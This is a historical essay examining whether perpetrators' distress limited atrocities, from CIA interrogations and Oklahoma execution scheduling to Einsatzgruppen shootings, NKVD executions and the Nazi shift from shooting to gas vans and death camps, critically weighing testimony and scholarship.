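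By 10 August the team thought it highly unlikely that Abu Zubaydah had the information the CIA wanted, and told headquarters that the methods were close to the legal limit. The head of the agency's counterterrorism centre told them to keep such legal judgements out of their written messages. Headquarters still believed that Abu Zubaydah was holding something back and told the interrogators to carry on. The harshest phase lasted until 23 August, two weeks after the warning about transfers. A later message, probably from the contractors, recommended that phase as a template for interrogating other important prisoners. According to Calabresi (2014), in Time, the CIA's programme of harsh interrogation ran until 2007.

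Strain did not stop the interrogation, and there is no sign that it made the interrogation shorter. It may have changed who was present, but the message of 9 August contained only a prediction of transfers and does not prove that anyone left. Even if three people had gone, the CIA could have replaced them. Losing a doctor might have caused more trouble than losing a guard, since the CIA had promised medical care, but headquarters had already agreed that the interrogation took priority over preventive medicine.

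The messages are much better evidence of distress than courtroom testimony, since the writers were not yet defending themselves to a judge. But the reluctance they record may not have been purely moral. A message of 11 August included doubts about legality along with a feeling that more pressure was futile, so fear of prosecution may have played a part. The messages also do not show how the two contractors felt, although they were the ones hurting the prisoner. The most visible distress came from people who had to watch, and their objections could not end the interrogation unless someone with authority acted on them. The chief of the base formally had that authority, since a July cable had given him the final say on whether to discontinue the methods.

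### Executioners who asked for more time

Prison execution teams kill under court orders, rarely more than a few times a year. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo studied how team members cope with this work. Moral disengagement means switching off one's own moral standards for a particular act, for instance by believing that someone else is responsible. In prisons in three Southern states, the researchers compared execution teams with staff who support the families of the victims and the condemned, and with guards who had no part in executions.

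The executioners were the most morally disengaged of the three groups. They gave the strongest moral, social and economic justifications for the death penalty and were the most likely to deny personal responsibility. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* reports that they were far more likely than uninvolved guards to agree that the condemned had lost important human qualities. According to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, staff filled in a questionnaire rating their agreement with 19 statements, including that murderers had forfeited their right to life.

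Executioners might develop these attitudes as a defence that lets them keep working, or guards who already think that murderers have forfeited their lives might be more likely to accept the job. The study compared groups at one time, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, the attitudes help a prison staff its team. According to La Nación's report, team members never talked about this part of their work, even with their families or one another. In Brazil, such secrecy was associated with worse burnout.

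In Oklahoma, strain on staff slowed executions. In January 2023 the state's new attorney general, Gentner Drummond, attended an execution and then asked the state's highest criminal court to leave 60 days between executions instead of 30. WTOP's *New Oklahoma AG seeks to slow pace of lethal injections* (2023) reported that he called the existing pace "unsustainable in the long run" and stressed the burden of training. The Oklahoma Attorney General's Office (2023) said the state had carried out four executions in nearly five months and had 21 more pending. The court agreed to the change within a week.

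A year later, Drummond and Steven Harpe, the head of the prison service, asked for 90 days between executions. Death Penalty Focus' *Oklahoma attorney general asks for 90-day intervals before next six executions* quotes Harpe as saying that even the 60-day pace was "too onerous and not sustainable". The Oklahoma Attorney General's Office explained on Harpe's behalf that rehearsals took employees away from their normal posts, and that a longer interval would protect the team's mental health and allow them to recover. ABA Journal's *Burdened prison staffers seeking more time between executions should 'suck it up'* reported that Gary Lumpkin, one of the court's judges, told officials to "suck it up". In May 2024 the court nevertheless set intervals of about 90 days, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Oklahoma Court Modifies Execution Scheduling Process*.

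The change cut the maximum pace from about twelve executions a year to four. For 21 prisoners, the time from the first execution to the last would grow from 600 days to 1,800, or nearly five years. Some prisoners may win an appeal or clemency in that time, or die of other causes. The state will still execute the rest, because the courts, not the prison service, decide who is to die.

Strain was not the only cause of the delay. The rehearsals kept people from other work, so a prison service short of staff might have asked for longer intervals even if nobody on the team was distressed. Nobody had to refuse to take part, because officials who supported the death penalty asked for the delay on the team's behalf. The court could easily grant it because it had no deadline to meet. CIA headquarters, by contrast, believed an attack might be coming and told its distressed staff to continue.

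## How organisers worked around reluctance

Himmler's commanders in the occupied Soviet Union were in a hurry, so they and their men looked for ways to make the shooting easier to bear. The sociologist Nestar Russell argues that the killers themselves devised most of these methods. Leaders in Berlin set the goal, and the squads found out by trial and error what their men could stand. Commanders met to compare methods, and the popular methods spread to other units.

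### What the shooting units changed

Two days after the invasion began, a police unit called Einsatzkommando Tilsit carried out its first mass shooting, at Gargždai in Lithuania. Two marksmen aimed at each victim and fired on an officer's command, which meant each could tell himself that the other had fired the fatal shot. In an affidavit reprinted by Klee and colleagues, Ohlendorf claimed that he always had several men shoot at once in Einsatzgruppe D, to "avoid any individual having to take direct, personal responsibility".

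Ohlendorf made this statement after the war, when it suited him to look considerate, so it does not prove that his units followed the rule. Togel, a policeman in one of them, described ten men shooting ten victims at a time. They fired together, but each man presumably knew whom he had hit. When several men did fire at one person, the wounds were worse to look at, as the SS man Felix Landau noted in his diary in July 1941. Russell infers from a photograph that Einsatzgruppe D later switched to single shooters. If he is right, the squads came to care more about avoiding the sight of such wounds than about sharing responsibility.

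Organisers made other changes that spared the men from seeing or touching the people they killed, such as making victims or local people dig the graves and having the victims face away. Distance was harder to arrange, because men who stood far back saw less but left wounded people among the dead. A senior German official in Belorussia complained to Berlin about survivors crawling out of the graves. Commanders then moved the shooters closer, which brought back the strain.

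Some units also avoided the victims who were hardest to shoot. After Einsatzgruppe A had killed 748 psychiatric patients in Lithuania, the army asked the group's commander, Franz Walter Stahlecker, to do the same at another hospital. He refused, and told Himmler that the army could do its own dirty work. The patients in Lithuania had panicked and ignored instructions, which made the shooting slower and more distressing. One of Stahlecker's units, Einsatzkommando 3, counted only 653 psychiatric patients among its 138,272 victims by February 1942, though there may not have been many more within its reach. The killers' strain protected some patients for a while, but the army still wanted hospital buildings for its troops, and Himmler decided to fly in a unit with gassing vehicles to kill the patients at three hospitals near Novgorod.

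### Rotation, specialists and shared guilt

Commanders also limited how long any one man had to shoot. At Babi Yar, according to Russell, the men worked in groups of thirty for an hour at a time. Kurt Werner said he shot for part of the morning, then loaded magazines while others took over, and in the afternoon led victims to the ravine.

Rotation needs more men, since each shoots for only part of the day, but it keeps them in service longer. It also adds to the pressure from comrades that Browning described, because everyone has a share of the killing to do. Once nearly everyone had killed, nobody was in a position to accuse anyone else. At least one squad leader sought this effect deliberately, making all his subordinates watch an execution partly so that none could later deny knowing about the massacres. Elsewhere shared guilt may have been a by-product of rotation, and there is little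 evidence that Berlin planned it.

Friedrich Jeckeln came to rely on specialists instead. He was Himmler's senior SS and police commander in the southern Soviet Union and later in the north, and he organised several of the largest massacres, including Babi Yar. By November 1941, near Riga, he preferred to use a few SS men who had shot at earlier massacres and no longer seemed to feel much, with others standing by to relieve them. He could do this because he already knew which men could stand the work. Using specialists spreads guilt less widely through the force, but a commander needs far fewer shooters, and the reluctant majority can guard, escort and drive.

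Separating shooting from other duties let each group blame another. Einsatzkommando 12, part of Ohlendorf's group, began with 80 to 100 men from several police and SS organisations. After the war, members testified that the SD chose the victims and wrote the reports, the Gestapo (secret police) and criminal police interrogated suspects, and the regular policemen and Waffen-SS guarded the sites and shot. A Gestapo man stressed that the SD had decided the victims' fate, and ordinary policemen stressed that it had given them their orders. Defendants had reason to say this whether or not it was true. Men from every group shot victims, so the division of labour cannot have shielded them as well as their testimony implies. Very few claimed to have asked to be excused.

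Official language hid some of the killing. Kay found in *Transition to Genocide* that the policemen and Waffen-SS reservists attached to Einsatzkommando 9 were officially "protection forces", although their main work was arrests and executions. In June 1942 an inspector reported to Berlin that three gas vans had "processed" 97,000 people. Such words were standard in official correspondence and may have made the reports easier for clerks to type, but they can have done little to help the men who shot people at the pits. Euphemism was probably more useful for secrecy and for deceiving the victims. In Kiev, the Germans put up posters ordering Jews to report for resettlement, and according to an Einsatzgruppe report, the victims believed they would be resettled until the moment of their execution.

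### Alcohol and evening gatherings

Alcohol is one of the best-documented ways squads dealt with the killing. Commanders gave the Tilsit men schnapps after each massacre. Alfred Filbert, who led Einsatzkommando 9, increased his men's vodka ration because he saw that the shootings were damaging morale. But men also regarded drink as payment. After the massacre that Togel described, the SD men got drunk while the regular policemen received nothing, and he remembered that the policemen were very angry.

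According to History News Network's *Literally drunk on genocide*, alcohol was used to reward killers, loosen their inhibitions and help them cope. A witness in Romanivka, Ukraine, recalled that the shooters had ordered a banquet in advance and took turns eating, drinking and shooting. In early 1942, at Nowy Targ in occupied Poland, a German official met a drunken Gestapo man who was celebrating his thousandth execution and had written the number 1,000 on a beer mat pinned to his chest.

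Westermann (2018) argues in *Drinking Rituals, Masculinity, and Mass Murder in Nazi Germany* that drinking bound the killers together and went with a kind of masculinity that they proved through violence. Westermann (2021), in *Drunk on Genocide*, goes further and describes them as intoxicated by murder. Heavy drinking is therefore weak evidence of reluctance, since it fits both men who dreaded the next day's shooting and men who looked forward to it. Drinking could also hinder the killing. Jeckeln tried a quick rotation of Latvian shooters during the killing of Riga's Jews, but soon gave it up because most of them were too drunk to do what he wanted.

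Himmler and his staff also considered the men's welfare. Killing orders from July 1941 told SS and police commanders to make sure that members of the execution squads came to no harm, and units held social evenings and excursions to erase the impressions of the day. In an order of 12 December 1941, Himmler told commanders it was their duty to see that none of these men became brutalised. After such tasks the men were to spend the evening together at table, with music and talks on German culture, and the gathering was never to end in drunkenness.

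The evenings were therefore deliberate policy, while the drinking began in the units, with their commanders' help and partly against Himmler's wishes. It is unclear whether the evenings helped. Men from two Einsatzgruppen units remembered their colleagues drinking in separate cliques after executions, and a policeman from Einsatzkommando 12 said that the men sometimes talked over the shootings in circles of comrades. A report to Berlin on 31 July 1941 claimed that the men kept up their morale because their superiors constantly reminded them of the "political necessity" of the work. The officers who wrote it had good reason to tell Berlin that they had the problem under control.

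### Auxiliaries and prisoners

Hitler insisted on 16 July 1941 that eastern Europeans must never carry arms. Nine days later Himmler authorised auxiliary police units of Ukrainians, Belorussians and men from the Baltic countries. He was copying the security police, who had already set up a Lithuanian battalion at the start of July. By Russell's figures there were 33,000 auxiliaries by the end of 1941 and 300,000 by January 1943, though many of them did ordinary guard and police work.

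Himmler gave a shortage of German police as his reason for using local men. Russell, following the historian Richard Breitman, suspects that Himmler also wanted to spare Germans the psychological strain of killing. A member of Einsatzgruppe A testified that his orders were to use local men for the dirty work "to preserve the psychological equilibrium of our own people". An interpreter in the Latvian port of Liepāja recalled that Germans had to form the firing squad only in the early days, before a Latvian squad took over. Karl Jäger, who commanded Einsatzkommando 3, reported that eight to ten reliable Germans had worked with Lithuanian partisans on massacres that killed more than 130,000 people in under five months.

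In August 1941, the squads at Belaya Tserkov in Ukraine shot the parents of about 90 small children but left the children alive. Paul Blobel, the commander of Sonderkommando 4a, ordered his subordinate August Häfner to have the children killed. Häfner later said that he objected to using the Waffen-SS, who were too young, and then to using his own men, who had small children themselves. After ten minutes of argument he suggested the Ukrainian militia, and nobody objected. He remembered the Ukrainians standing around trembling before they fired. Häfner was excusing himself, but even by his own account, his reluctance changed only who shot the children.

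The Ukrainians' trembling suggests that auxiliaries did not find the work easy either. Jeckeln said at his trial that Latvians had strong nerves for such executions, and some auxiliaries hated Jews more violently than the Germans did. Others had little choice, since many came from camps where the Germans were letting captured Soviet soldiers starve, and service was a way out. The policemen Browning studied at Józefów risked their comrades' goodwill if they refused, but a former prisoner could fear being sent back to starve.

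In the death camps the SS forced Jewish prisoners to remove and burn the bodies, killed those who refused, and eventually murdered most of the rest. German officials knew that this work harmed the people who did it. In May 1942 August Becker, who inspected the gas vans, wrote to Berlin that some units were making their own men unload the bodies and warned of "enormous psychological and physical damage".

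### Soviet executioners

The Soviet political police, the NKVD, shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, according to its own records. It relied more on keeping its killers few and separate than on comforting them. Moscow gave each region quotas, in which "first category" meant death. Three-man panels sentenced people from lists without seeing them. Small teams then shot the prisoners, usually at night. Officials told many families that their relatives had been sentenced to ten years in a camp without the right to write letters.

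In the spring of 1940 the NKVD killed about 22,000 Polish prisoners, including some 6,300 at Kalinin, north-west of Moscow. Dmitry Tokarev, who had headed the NKVD there, told Soviet prosecutors in 1991 that a team came from Moscow under Vasily Blokhin, the service's chief executioner. He said the first transport brought about 300 people, more than the team could easily kill before daylight, so later ones brought about 250. When the killing was over, the Moscow men held a banquet in their railway carriage. That October Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, rewarded 125 people with extra pay.

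The Germans were not alone in using secrecy, specialists, euphemism, drink and bonuses. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS commander in Belorussia, claimed after the war that Stalin always had people suited to mass execution, whereas Germans were not. That claim was convenient for a German defendant. There are far fewer stories of strain among Soviet executioners, but almost none of them had to explain their shootings in court, whereas West German trials produced many of the stories about the Einsatzgruppen.

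### Authorisation, routine and dehumanisation

In 1973 Herbert Kelman, an American social psychologist, proposed a general explanation of massacres carried out under orders, using the American killings at My Lai in Vietnam as a leading example. He thought hatred was not enough to explain them, and described three processes that weaken the restraints that normally stop people from killing. Authorisation means that an order from a legitimate authority seems to relieve a person of the moral choice. Routinisation breaks the work into regular tasks, so that people concentrate on doing their job properly and have few occasions to question it. Dehumanisation means that killers stop seeing the victims as individuals who belong to a community and deserve moral concern.

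Milgram's experiments support the view that authorisation matters. When the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers continued to the highest shock, compared with about two-thirds when he stayed. When volunteers did a subsidiary task while someone else pressed the switch, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. Russell compares them to Germans who rounded up and guarded victims for auxiliaries to shoot. He also points out that in Milgram's pilot studies, volunteers looked away from the victim, whom they could see through a translucent screen. Milgram then replaced the screen with a wall, having learned from the volunteers what made the task bearable, much as commanders learned from their shooting squads.

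Milgram's volunteers may have been cooperating with the experimenter rather than submitting to him. When Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, partly repeated the experiment in the 2000s, no volunteer continued after hearing the bluntest instruction, that they had no other choice. Volunteers were more willing to continue when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the study. If killers behave the same way, belief in the purpose matters more than a direct order.

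In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), the Belgian neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues studied how following orders affects people's sense of having caused the result. Volunteers took turns at a keyboard. One key earned them a little money by giving a partner a painful but harmless electric shock or by taking some of the partner's money, and the other key did nothing. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them which key to press. A tone followed each press, and they estimated the delay between the two. People tend to judge such a delay as shorter when they act voluntarily. The volunteers judged it longer under orders, as if the result were less their own doing.

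In a 2020 brain-scanning study by Caspar and others, volunteers rated the shocks they gave under orders as less painful for the victim than those they chose to give, although they knew the strength was the same. They also felt less responsible, and brain regions associated with empathy responded less. The shocks were mild and the volunteers had agreed to take part, so the study doesn't show how orders affect someone who kills all day. If the effect does carry over, orders would ease some of the killers' distress even if commanders didn't rotate them or give them schnapps.

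In late 1941, trains brought Jews from Germany to the occupied east, which provided a rough natural test of whether dehumanisation made killing easier. Wilhelm Kube, the German governor in Minsk, had called the local Jews "animalistic hordes" but did not want to shoot Jews from "our cultural milieu". Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police under Himmler, overruled him. Russell thinks the shooters found it harder to kill people who looked and sounded like themselves, and that this helps explain why the SS put most of these deportees into ghettos instead of killing them on arrival. But Jäger's unit shot nearly 3,000 of them soon after they reached Kaunas, and Himmler's policy towards German Jews was unsettled at the time.

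### Conviction and ambition

Historians who stress ideology think that explanations like these overemphasise the killers' comfort. Goldhagen argued that the killers believed in what they were doing. Michael Wildt, who studied the leaders of the SS office that directed the Einsatzgruppen, described educated men with settled convictions that they wanted to act on. According to German History Intersections' *A Volunteer for a “Special Action”*, Walter Mattner, a much lower-ranking police administrator at Mogilev in Belorussia, volunteered for a mass execution and felt especially German because he had taken part. He wrote to his wife that his hand shook a little at the first truckload but that by the tenth he was aiming calmly. He was not trying to persuade a judge, and a belief that his victims threatened his own children seems to have helped him more than any arrangement by his superiors.

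Ambition is easiest to see among commanders. On 12 August 1941 Himmler summoned Jeckeln to explain his brigade's lack of activity. At the end of that month Jeckeln assembled several units at Kamianets-Podilskyi, in western Ukraine, and had them shoot 23,600 people in the largest massacre of the campaign until then. He radioed the figures to Berlin and won Himmler's praise.

Russell credits the improved shooting methods with most of the rise in killing after the middle of August. But the SS was also adding men, and its units were beginning to kill whole communities, including women and children. Either change would have raised the toll even if the shooters had felt as bad as before. No unit is known to have worked without any of these supports, so there is nothing to compare the results with. Raul Hilberg, one of the first historians of the Holocaust, wrote that most members of the shooting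 squads were drunk most of the time and that only the "idealists" did without alcohol. If so, the most convinced killers needed the least help, and a commander with enough of them could have managed without alcohol.

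## The strain on the shooters and the move to gas

While commanders in the field were making the shootings easier for the shooters to bear, the SS was looking for a way to kill without shooting. By December 1941 it was using gas vans, sealed lorries in which the victims died from exhaust fumes, and in 1942 it murdered most of its victims in the gas chambers of camps in Poland. Many accounts attribute the change to the killers' distress. The Jewish Museum in Prague explains in *Mobile gas chambers (Gaswagen)* that Himmler and the SS leadership promoted the vans as a relief for the killing squads.

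The move from shooting to gas is the best-known example of reluctance limiting an atrocity. If it is a good example, we should find that leaders complained of strain before they looked for another method, gave strain as their reason at the time, and largely stopped shooting once they had gas.

### Reports of strain in 1941

Heydrich's staff in Berlin condensed the Einsatzgruppen's reports into eleven "Activity and Situation Reports" between 31 July 1941 and the end of March 1942, according to Holocaust Denial on Trial, a website with evidence from a libel case over Holocaust denial. The first contains the claim that reminders of "political necessity" kept up the men's morale. The lines before this claim, which Klee and colleagues reprint, state that the men had coped well with the physical stress and that the large number of killings had also placed extreme psychological demands on them.

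The report dates from less than six weeks into the campaign, when most of the victims were still men. Nobody yet had a reason to invent strain as a defence in court, so it is good evidence that the officers saw a real problem. But it contains no request for a new method or for fewer killings.

The strain was also known outside the SS. In November 1941 Helmuth von Moltke, a lawyer who opposed the Nazis, wrote to his wife about a hospital for SS men who had broken down while executing women and children. Russell quotes the letter and cites an army psychiatrist who treated many of the affected men and believed that about 20% of the shooters suffered from disorders connected with the killings. The figure is rough, because a doctor sees the men who fall ill and has to guess at the rest. Even if it was right and all of these men stopped shooting for good, an organiser could have replaced them.

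Holocaust Controversies (2016), a blog that uses archive documents to rebut Holocaust deniers, quotes several men of Police Reserve Battalion 9, whose companies served with the Einsatzgruppen until December 1941. One said that he and all his comrades were physically and mentally finished after a shooting operation. Another remembered a sergeant who had a nervous breakdown during a two-day execution. The officer who took over the battalion after it left Russia recalled that it had sent one man to an asylum for firing his pistol for no reason. The men spoke to investigators between 1962 and 1965 and had the usual motives for dwelling on their suffering. They described general exhaustion but mentioned few individual breakdowns.

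Some commanders also broke down. In *The Holocaust as a Moral Choice*, Grobman retells August Häfner's story that his superior, Paul Blobel, collapsed in early July 1941, talking confusedly, saying that it was impossible to shoot so many Jews, and threatening army officers with a pistol. A doctor gave him an injection and had him taken to hospital in Lublin. He was back by August, when he ordered the shooting of the children at Belaya Tserkov, and at the end of September his unit took part in the killings at Babi Yar.

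Other commanders left for good. Erwin Schulz, who led Einsatzkommando 5, asked for a new posting in September and got his old job back at a police academy in Berlin. Otto Rasch, the head of Einsatzgruppe C, went on leave and did not return, and Max Thomas replaced him. Arthur Nebe, who commanded Einsatzgruppe B and also headed Germany's criminal police, went home in November. His friend Hans Bernd Gisevius described him as depressed and a shadow of himself, though Gisevius was defending Nebe's reputation after the war. Einsatzgruppe B had reported 45,467 killings by 14 November, about the time Nebe left. It reported some 26,000 more by the end of the year under his successor, Erich Naumann, a higher weekly average than under Nebe.

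### Himmler at Minsk

Accounts of how the SS turned to gas usually begin with the shooting that Himmler watched on 15 August 1941. Wolff's accounts of Himmler's sickness changed over time and are of little help, but there is better evidence for other parts of the day. Himmler's diary records that he attended an execution of "partisans and Jews" near Minsk. The police lieutenant who commanded one of the firing squads told investigators in 1963 that his men had brought 120 to 150 prisoners, mostly Jews, from the prison in Minsk. After the first volley, he said, Himmler walked up to the pit, saw that one man was still alive, and told the lieutenant to shoot him.

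Almost all the evidence for what Himmler concluded from the shooting comes from Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the senior SS and police commander in the region. Bach-Zelewski said he told Himmler to look at the eyes of the men in the squad, said they were finished for life, and asked what kind of followers were being trained: "Either neurotics or savages!" He also said that Himmler visited an asylum later that day and ordered Nebe to kill the patients by a more humane method, because shooting put too much strain on the squad.

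Bach-Zelewski told this story in 1945 and 1946, when he was a captured SS general with his own massacres to explain, and he said in it that he had protested. He also claimed that the people shot that morning were convicted partisans and their helpers, but the police lieutenant said he could not understand how anyone present could take it for a military execution of criminals. Both Bach-Zelewski and the leader of Einsatzkommando 8 claimed to have pushed Himmler into taking responsibility for the killing in a speech to the men.

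Other evidence supports some of the story. Himmler's diary, which was not available when Bach-Zelewski first gave his account, also mentions the visit to the asylum. The day after the shooting, Bach-Zelewski cabled the SS commander in western Poland to ask for a demonstration by Herbert Lange, whose unit had been gassing psychiatric patients there. Bach-Zelewski's distress was also real, since the chief SS doctor wrote to Himmler in March 1942 that Bach-Zelewski was suffering from nervous exhaustion related to the shootings of Jews he had supervised. He recovered, went on to direct the war against partisans, and commanded the suppression of the Warsaw uprising in 1944.

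But Holocaust Controversies' *Gas Chambers at the Aktion Reinhard Camps* (2011) shows that Nebe had ordered the help of a chemist from Berlin just before Himmler arrived. Nebe was therefore probably looking for another way to kill before Himmler saw any shooting at Minsk. The visit may have given him his superior's backing, which would matter a good deal in the SS, but it can't have given him the idea.

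### From the asylums to the gas vans

The German state had been gassing psychiatric patients since the winter of 1939–40, in a programme it called "euthanasia". Lange's unit gassed patients in occupied Poland in a mobile gas chamber. Beer, in *The Development of the Gas-van in the Murdering of the Jews*, cites a letter in which Lange's superior reported that the unit had "evacuated" 1,588 patients from a camp at Soldau in May and June 1940. The technical institute of Nebe's criminal police supplied gas for the programme, so he knew the method and the people who used it.

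In September 1941 Nebe called Albert Widmann, a chemist from this institute, to Belorussia. They killed some patients near Minsk with explosives, which went badly, and others at Mogilev with engine exhaust. In October Einsatzgruppe B reported killing 632 patients at Minsk and 836 at Mogilev. Widmann later testified that Nebe had said he could not ask his men to shoot incurable patients. Widmann had also discussed with his superior the difficulty of taking the gas cylinders used in Germany to Russia.

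Stahlecker, the commander of Einsatzgruppe A, was having the same trouble when he refused to shoot more patients for the army. On 4 October, Himmler decided to fly Lange's unit to the hospitals near Novgorod instead. Russell notes a gap in Lange's known killings in Poland during October, so the unit could have made the trip, but nobody has shown that it did.

The use of gas to kill patients is one of the clearest cases in which reluctance affected the organisers' choice of method. Stahlecker objected to shooting patients, and gas let Himmler get round his refusal. Einsatzkommando 5 also complained of a heavy mental burden after shooting patients in Kiev. The same units went on shooting Jewish women and children by the thousand, and Stahlecker's objection did not extend to them.

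The institute then proposed a van that would kill people with its own exhaust, and Heydrich's headquarters had it built. The SS tested the first one on prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp in early November 1941, and the vans were in use by the end of November or the beginning of December. Beer found no documents about them from before 1942, so the evidence for why they were built comes mostly from what participants said at trials and to investigators.

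August Becker, a chemist who had worked in the "euthanasia" programme, told West German investigators in 1960 that Himmler and Viktor Brack, one of the programme's managers, had agreed to use its staff for large-scale gassing in the east. The staff were idle because Hitler had officially halted the programme's gassings in August 1941. According to Becker, commanders of the Einsatzgruppen were complaining more and more that the firing squads could not stand the mass shootings indefinitely, and some of the men had ended up in mental asylums. When Becker moved to Heydrich's headquarters in December 1941, Walther Rauff, who ran the technical department, told him that the gassing programme had begun because the strain was no longer bearable.

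Rauff gave the same reason after the war. He said he couldn't tell whether he had had misgivings about the vans, because what mattered most to him was that the shootings were a great strain on the men and the vans would remove it. A mechanic who worked on the first van remembered his superior telling him that the squads were close to nervous breakdown.

These men had built, fitted out or inspected machines for murder, so they had a motive to say the aim was to relieve exhausted comrades rather than to kill more people. But their accounts agree with one another and with that of Jeckeln, who was in a different position. In Soviet custody in December 1945, he testified that Himmler had told him four years earlier that shooting was too complicated, needed people who could shoot, and had a bad effect on the men, and that it would be best to use the gas vans. In this account, strain on the men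 was one of three reasons, and the other two were practical.

Becker's letter to Rauff of 16 May 1942 is better evidence, since he wrote it in secret to his own superior during the killing. The men had complained to him of headaches after each unloading of bodies, and he was worried enough about the psychological damage to ask for orders protecting them. Several commanders knew of the damage but still had their own men do the unloading, because they feared that prisoners might use the chance to escape.

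The vans moved the strain from shooting to unloading the bodies. Becker said that when he saw the killing at Minsk in 1942, he could not take any more and left for Berlin after three days. There he complained to Rauff's deputy that the crews were operating the vans incorrectly.

### Rival explanations for the use of gas

Most historians accept that strain on the shooters played some part in the move to gas. They disagree about how much other factors mattered, and partly about which change needs explaining, because the gas vans sent to the Einsatzgruppen and the camps built in Poland were separate projects.

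Speed is the obvious alternative explanation for the move to gas. Peter Longerich wrote in an expert report for the libel case, published by Holocaust Denial on Trial, that Nazi policy between the summers of 1941 and 1942 aimed at murdering "more and more people in ever shorter time intervals". He was describing the policy as a whole, not gas in particular. In his biography of Himmler, he also links Himmler's search for other methods to the visit to Minsk, so he does not treat the strain on the shooters as an invention.

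Speed does not explain the move to gas vans well. A memorandum of 5 June 1942 reports that three vans had been used to kill 97,000 people since December. Klee and colleagues attribute the memorandum to Becker, while TracesOfWar's *Letter of Willy Just about the gas vans* attributes it to Just. Its total works out to roughly 200 people a day for each van, whereas the shooters at Babi Yar killed 33,771 people in two days. Speed may still explain the gas chambers in the camps, which were much larger than the vans.

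The use of vans fits a shortage of men better than it fits strain on the shooters, because a van needed only a driver or two and some guards. Grobman, drawing on the historian Konrad Kwiet, writes that by the summer of 1941 the SS and police did not have the manpower to murder all the Jews in the conquered areas at once. In July Nebe told Berlin that a "solution" was impractical in his area because there were so many Jews. Einsatzgruppe C reported on 3 November that it had killed some 75,000 Jews but that this method would not solve the "Jewish problem". Neither complaint was about the men's nerves. When the SS ordered more vans that winter, it switched to a much larger model, and Beer concludes that the main aim was to kill more people at a time. The SS kept building the large vans even though they could not move off the road in wet weather.

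The argument that the SS turned to gas for secrecy rests on a letter that Erhard Wetzel, an official in the ministry for the occupied east, drafted on 25 October 1941. According to a summary by PHDN, a French website that documents and rebuts Holocaust denial, Wetzel noted that Brack had agreed to help set up "gassing devices", and that these would help end unfortunate public displays. Shootings often drew spectators, which some officials disliked. But the vans provided little secrecy. In his letter of May 1942, whose original text German History in Documents and Images publishes, Becker reported that the vans of Einsatzgruppe D had become so well known that even civilians called them "death vans". He had them disguised as caravans by fitting window shutters to the sides, but he did not think this would keep them secret for long.

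Beer's history of the gas vans explains them as a deliberate use of experience gained in the "euthanasia" killings. Lange's unit had been gassing patients in Poland for more than a year before the invasion of the Soviet Union, when no German police unit had yet spent months shooting families. The SS had a tested method, experts who understood it and, from August 1941, staff with nothing to do. Beer also accepts that Himmler asked for a new method after watching the shooting at Minsk, so on his account the strain on the shooters prompted the SS to adapt a technique it already had. This seems the most convincing explanation of the vans, though it relies partly on Bach-Zelewski's testimony and so shares its weaknesses.

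Strain explains much less about the camps. Browning's account of the autumn of 1941, in a report published by PHDN, centres on two decisions about other Jews. In September Himmler announced Hitler's wish to clear Germany and the Czech lands of Jews as quickly as possible, and deportations to the Łódź ghetto began on 15 October. The regime also banned Jews from emigrating overseas. Once it intended to murder Jews from all of Europe, it needed places to kill people who arrived by train, and mobile squads were poorly suited to that.

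Christian Gerlach, a historian of the German occupation of Belorussia, found signs of such a plan at Mogilev. The SS ordered a large crematorium for the town, and Gerlach argues that the SS meant to add a gas chamber and kill Jews from western and central Europe there. It gave up the plan in 1942 because the waterways that would have carried the victims were too badly damaged. Russell retells Gerlach's argument but still gives weight to the strain of shooting German Jews. Even so, the Germans eventually shot the Jews at Minsk over whom Kube had protested.

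### Shooting after the arrival of gas

The Einsatzgruppen received too few gas vans to replace their firing squads. Holocaust Controversies cites a report of 1 March 1942 that lists four vans for the whole of Einsatzgruppe B, two small and two large. Both large vans had arrived damaged after colliding with each other. The group reported a further 62,600 or so killings between the start of 1942 and mid-December, a monthly average less than half that of 1941. It had already murdered many of the Jews within its reach, which probably explains most of the fall, but there is no sign that the vans let it kill faster. The security police in Minsk also asked for more vans in 1942 because they could not keep up with the killing.

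Across the occupied Soviet Union, Germans and their auxiliaries kept shooting Jews until the retreat. At Ponary, outside Vilnius, the shootings continued into early July 1944, less than two weeks before the Red Army took the city. Russell estimates that about a quarter of Jewish victims were shot. Matthäus's figure of roughly 2 million shot in the Soviet Union alone would make the share closer to a third.

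The killings around Lublin in November 1943 are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that German forces could no longer bear to shoot. Prisoners had revolted at Treblinka in August and at Sobibor in October, and Himmler feared more resistance from the Jews still working in labour camps in the district. On 3 and 4 November, in an operation the SS called "Harvest Festival", SS men and police shot about 42,000 Jews at Majdanek, Trawniki and Poniatowa, a larger massacre than Babi Yar. Reserve Police Battalion 101, which had carried out the massacre at Józefów, helped to guard the victims.

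The SS shot its victims at Majdanek, although the camp had gas chambers, because it wanted to kill everyone before the prisoners could organise and the Operation Reinhard camps had stopped gassing. It brought in shooters from several cities and finished in two days. The massacre shows that the SS could still find enough shooters at short notice, two years after Rauff had called the strain unbearable. It does not prove that shooting had never troubled the shooters, because many of them had probably killed before, and the men who could not stand the work had had two years to get out of it.

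### How much of the change reluctance explains

Reluctance explains the move to gas better for psychiatric patients in the Soviet Union than for other victims. Nebe would not ask his men to shoot the patients, Stahlecker refused outright, and in both cases the SS turned to people who had gassed patients before. But German officials had already chosen gas for patients in Germany and Poland, for reasons unrelated to exhausted shooters.

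The strain on the shooters probably explains part of the decision to send vans to the Einsatzgruppen, and perhaps the timing. Too many participants gave strain as the reason for all of them to have made it up, and Becker's letter shows that the men's health was a concern in 1942. But the same officials also wanted to save manpower and kill more people, and they already had the technique. Nobody can say whether the SS would have built the vans if its shooters had not been under strain, though Lange's unit had earlier used gas without that motive.

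The strain on the shooters influenced the gas chambers in Poland least. The SS built them to murder ghetto populations and deportees, using experienced staff and a killing method from the "euthanasia" programme. A wish to spare the shooters may have made gas more attractive to Himmler, but he would have needed some way to kill these people even if shooting had caused no distress.

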